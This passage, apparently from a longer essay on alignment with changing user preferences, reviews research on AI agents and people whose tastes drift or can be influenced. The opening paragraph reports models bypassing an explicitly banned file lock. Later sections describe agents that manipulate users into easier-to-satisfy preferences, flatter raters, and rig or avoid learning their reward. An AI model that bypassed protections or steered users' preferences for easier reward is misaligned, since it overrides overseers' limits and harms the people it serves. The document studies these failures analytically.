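In the remaining scenario, the model had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. It could reasonably have wondered whether the lock was deliberate or a leftover setting. Lim and Neo removed that doubt by adding an explicit ban on bypassing the protection to the project's instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then completely stopped bypassing it, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued. Uncertainty about what it was allowed to do can't easily explain this, since the instructions explicitly banned the bypass.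 Crane argues that written rules are only advice to an agent and that the systems it uses have to enforce the limits, for instance with access tokens that cannot delete anything. That seems right for a model that ignores a clear prohibition.

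## A user whose preferences change during the interaction

The users in the coding tests kept the same wishes throughout, whether or not the agent asked about them. Most of the models so far also keep θ fixed from the start. Real preferences can change in several ways. A runner may have no opinion on carbon-fibre plates until she sees a pair of shoes that has them. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning may slowly go off it. A customer may come to like a product because an assistant keeps recommending it.

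A taste that drifts by itself needs only a small change to the model. The belief update has to sum over the old values of θ, as it does over the old states of a changing world. Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure that its principal prefers coffee to tea, and her preference switches with probability 0.02 each week. After a week without new evidence, the robot should be

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932

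sure of coffee, and after a year only about 55 per cent. It then has a reason to ask again. Drift also softens the problem of fully updated deference, because a robot that once had nothing left to learn from its principal will later have something to learn again.

The other two cases are harder. A person can't report a preference she hasn't formed yet, and an agent that can change her preferences can also change the standard for judging its work.

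### Preferences that only come up later

*ACCORD* (2026) tests language-model agents with simulated users who don't reveal everything they want at the start. In 100 scenarios, the agent buys a product from a simulated shop with 1.2 million items. In another 100, it makes two to four travel bookings, choosing each from about 14 options. A shopper has about five preferences on average and a traveller about 11. Each preference is one of four types:

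- A hard underspecified preference is a firm requirement that the user reveals only if the agent asks.
- A soft underspecified preference is one she can give up for partial credit, but she admits this only after the agent reports difficulty.
- An unachievable preference is one that nothing on offer satisfies. Once the agent tells her so, she accepts an alternative.
- A triggered preference comes up only when the agent mentions the specific feature. She deflects general questions.

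One shopper, for example, wants strawberry protein powder without dairy or gluten for at most $45. She will settle for vanilla when she hears that strawberry is unavailable. She also wants a pack of 19 servings, but this comes up only if the agent mentions that size.

The simulated user's instructions contain all of this from the beginning, so θ is technically fixed and only what she is ready to say changes. Her preferences don't drift on their own, and the agent can't persuade her to adopt new ones. *ACCORD* therefore tests whether agents can draw out a preference the user already has, which is the easiest of the three departures to score.

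The scoring counts every preference, including those that never came up. If it counted only the preferences the user had stated, an agent could gain by keeping quiet. Suppose the agent has satisfied all four of her stated preferences, and mentioning one more feature would bring up a fifth that it can't satisfy. It would score 4/4 if it kept quiet and 4/5 if it mentioned the feature. *ACCORD* can avoid this because its designers wrote the full list of preferences, but a company that relies on customer ratings has no such list.

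Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models. With an ordinary prompt that asks for a short reason before each action, it satisfied every preference in 25.7 per cent of shopping scenarios and 21.0 per cent of travel scenarios. Its average scores on tasks it completed, where 1 is the maximum, differed widely between types:

| Type of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | 0.80 | 0.88 |
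| Soft underspecified | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The soft scores are high partly because a miss still earns credit, between 0.3 and 0.7 in the travel tasks. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest type for all models on both tasks. That is true of shopping, but on travel three of the five models, including Claude, scored lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones with this prompt. One likely reason is that an agent comparing 14 hotels will mention many of their features anyway, whereas an agent searching a million products may never come across the feature that matters.

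Some of the failures also come from the simulated user, which in checks revealed a triggered preference only 75 to 78 per cent of the time after the agent had named the right feature. The shopping scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences in total, so small differences between models on these preferences mean little.

### Making the agent settle its uncertainty first

The researchers also tried a prompt called UncReAct, which requires the agent to begin every step by declaring whether it is uncertain about a preference that bears on its next decision. If it is, it must write to the user instead of searching or booking; otherwise, it must act without writing to the user.

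The prompt harmed the weaker models. On travel, Llama-3.1-70B completed 95.7 per cent of its tasks without the prompt and 22.5 per cent with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 100 to 57 per cent. Both kept asking questions until they reached the conversation limit. For the two GPT models and Claude, the change in overall task score ranged from −0.02 to +0.03. Claude sent far more messages on travel, 7.5 per task instead of 4.5, but its score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816.

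This prompt seems badly suited to triggered preferences, because the agent has to search to find a feature before it can mention it, and the prompt forbids searching while the agent is uncertain. *ACCORD* concludes that agents need training rather than prompting. One prompt is weak evidence for that, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Which Bob should the system please?

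*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that can change the person it serves. In its model, a dynamic reward MDP, θ represents everything that affects the person's ratings, including her moods and beliefs. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and her next θ. Each θ has its own reward function, which can also rate actions taken while she has a different θ.

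In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original self. The original Bob values doing nothing at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. The converted Bob values doing nothing at −100 and being shown a conspiracy theory at 100. Suppose Bob starts as his original self and the system acts three times.

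| Preferences used to judge all three actions | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| His preferences at the time of each action | 30 | 100 |
| His final preferences | 30 | 300 |

The 100 in the middle row is −100 + 100 + 100, since Bob is still his original self when he sees the first conspiracy theory. Judged by his preferences at the time of each action, converting him is worthwhile only if the system acts at least three times. With two actions, it would get 0 for converting him and 20 for doing nothing. Judging by his final preferences gives the system the most reason to manipulate him, since the converted Bob approves of his own conversion, which makes it worthwhile even with a single action.

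Following Bob's initial preferences leads to the right choice here, but only because most readers would side with those preferences. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard requires the system to keep him one, and to convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

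Existing training methods resemble these standards, at least under simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that learns from each click roughly optimises for the user's preferences at the time of the click. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished responses is closer to optimising for final preferences, which would help explain why such models flatter their raters. Learning a reward function once and then optimising it for a long time corresponds to optimising for initial preferences.

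Making the system more short-sighted is not a reliable remedy. If the system considered only two steps and judged each by Bob's preferences at the time, shortening its horizon to one step would protect him. But clickbait raises a user's reward now and lowers her trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait that a more far-sighted system would avoid.

### Why more knowledge would not settle it

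The system in Bob's example knows everything about him, including how he will change, so uncertainty about his preferences isn't why the three standards disagree. Asking Bob wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because his answer depends on the preferences he has when asked.

Adding θ to the state, as the first section did, doesn't help either. When θ is fixed, the reward R(s, a; θ) has only one meaning. When θ can change, the most natural reading of the formula is that it rates each action by the person's θ at that moment, which is the standard that favours converting Bob after three steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that a designer who adds θ to the state has either adopted that standard without arguing for it or left the choice open.

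Rewards and transitions alone can't determine the right choice. Carroll and colleagues describe a personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and on the sofa. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she is energised. The rewards and transitions are exactly the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the system in Bob's case to leave him alone.

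The problem of scale from the tea example also arises here. If Bob's ratings after conversion were half as large, at −50 and 50, judging by his preferences at the time would give −100 + 50 + 50 = 0 for converting him, less than the 30 for doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that allows influence only if the agent's policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy beats under some θ without doing worse under another. This would allow help that every version of a person welcomes. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, which seems right. But the same is true in Diana's case, so the trainer would never nudge her.

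Their examples are small and assume that the designers know how people change and what "doing nothing" means. Real systems would have to learn the first and define the second. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that once a model includes changing preferences, someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. It suggests stricter requirements for systems that persist, personalise or have a large influence than for those with slight, brief effects. This is a sensible way to limit the problem, since an agent that books one flight has far less opportunity to change a person's preferences than a companion app used every day.

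### Repairing a gate and changing a taste

An agent can also change hidden facts about the world. If the delivery robot finds that the gate is faulty and repairs it, the value of the trip rises from 0.1 to 8.1. The robot can compare these figures directly because a delivered parcel is worth 10 both before and after the repair.

Suppose the robot has only water to offer a principal who wants coffee. Water is worth 4 to her, but the robot could persuade her to like it so much that it would be worth 10. The persuasion gains 6 by her new preferences and nothing by her old ones, and she may also resent having been persuaded. The robot could predict the effect of its persuasion perfectly and still not know which preferences to use in evaluating it.

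A robot can also tamper with evidence. If it covers the sensor on the gate, it has less information and the gate is no more likely to open. Tampering with evidence about preferences is equally useless if the robot's goal is to satisfy preferences that exist independently of the evidence. But some agents' goals are defined by the answer they receive, and these agents can gain by making sure they receive one that is easier to satisfy.

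### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability, P(R | h), once the complete history h is known. The reward function that the agent can expect to end up with under a policy π is the average

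Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R,

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions. The process is riggable if this average depends on π, because the agent can then push its own goal in one direction. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function, so that the agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment it is in.

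In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is easier and gives a reward of 10, while success as a doctor gives 1. The same learning rule can have different properties depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Goal the child can expect | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Even odds, whichever parent the child asks | Uninfluenceable |
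| Banker or doctor with equal probability, independently of each other | Even odds, whichever parent the child asks | Not riggable, but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor, for certain | Banker after asking the mother, doctor after asking the father | Riggable |

In the riggable case, a child who maximises reward asks the mother, even if asking her subtracts 1 under both goals, because 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker is still more than 1 as a doctor. Asking the father would have been better under either goal alone, so the child accepts a guaranteed loss to end up with the easier goal.

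An agent can manipulate its goal even when it can't change the odds of each possible goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, with the goal of winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it has to lose whichever side it plays. The chance that its goal is a win for white remains one half, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

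They also trained agents on a small grid where each step subtracts 0.1 and an agent that hasn't asked gives each career a probability of one half. In one test, both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the agent knew this. It avoided asking and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's goal, this was worth −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9.

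The drinks robot had no reason to avoid an answer it could get without giving anything up, because the answer only told it about a taste the user already had. This agent does have a reason, because the answer replaces an easy goal with a harder one. In another test, the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" but still walked over to ask her, because only a spoken answer could make banking its goal.

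Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to what would have happened under some fixed policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by doing this. On the grid, an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say neither asked needlessly nor stayed silent when that was convenient.

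An assistance game with a fixed θ is uninfluenceable in this sense because the robot's observations only reveal a θ that was set from the start. This no longer holds if the robot's actions can change θ and its goal changes to match. Judging the robot's actions by the preferences the person would have had without it would restore the property. But as Carroll and colleagues note, a teacher or therapist would then get no credit for a change that would not have happened otherwise. The robot would also need to know what the person would have wanted without its influence.

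Armstrong and colleagues also concede that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide much more in advance, which learning from people was meant to avoid.

### Guarantees when preferences vary from round to round

A guarantee is still possible for some kinds of preference change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person and an assistant who play T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that only she knows. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preferences may change in any way between rounds, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins.

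The difficulty is to develop a shared code, so that her actions tell the assistant what she wants. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one that maps her preferences to actions and one that maps her actions to the assistant's responses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define regret as

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward achieved),

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Their algorithms keep regret to the order of T^(3/4), or √T if the two agree beforehand on how a string of her actions encodes a new policy for the assistant, in both cases up to logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round would be 0.1 or 0.01, and it shrinks towards zero as play continues.

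The factor of 0.63 still applies, however, so if the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches only 0.57. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They obtain this factor by treating the assistant's policy as a set of action pairs from which the person picks the best for her current preference. Each further pair adds less when she already has more good ones, and fast methods already exist that reach 63 per cent of the optimum for problems with such diminishing returns.

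The guarantee requires both players to run the prescribed algorithms. The person has to keep computing a good joint plan from her past preferences and change it rarely, while the assistant adapts to her. Few people would do this. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, unlike the robot in CIRL. And the person always knows her current preference, so the result doesn't cover the runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates.

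The condition that the sequence is fixed in advance allows tastes that follow the seasons but not tastes that respond to the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the assistant has to name the right one, and the person has only two signals. An opponent who sets the person's preference after studying all earlier rounds can always choose one that the pair will communicate correctly at most half the time. In hindsight, a fixed code that left out the rarest preference would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The pair's success rate is therefore at least 1/6 below that of the best fixed code, however long they play.

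This calculation compares the pair's reward with the full reward of the best code. With three preferences, the argument does not work against the weaker 63 per cent standard, because 63 per cent of two thirds is 0.42, which is less than one half. With ten preferences and nine signals, the standard is about 0.57, and the opponent can still limit the pair to one half.

Real users don't choose their tastes to defeat their assistants, so a better guarantee might be possible under a milder form of influence. But low regret would not show that the influence was acceptable, because regret compares policies on the preferences that occurred and rates each round by the preference held at the time. An assistant could therefore persuade its user to want whatever is easiest to provide, match the best fixed pair on those preferences, and have no regret.
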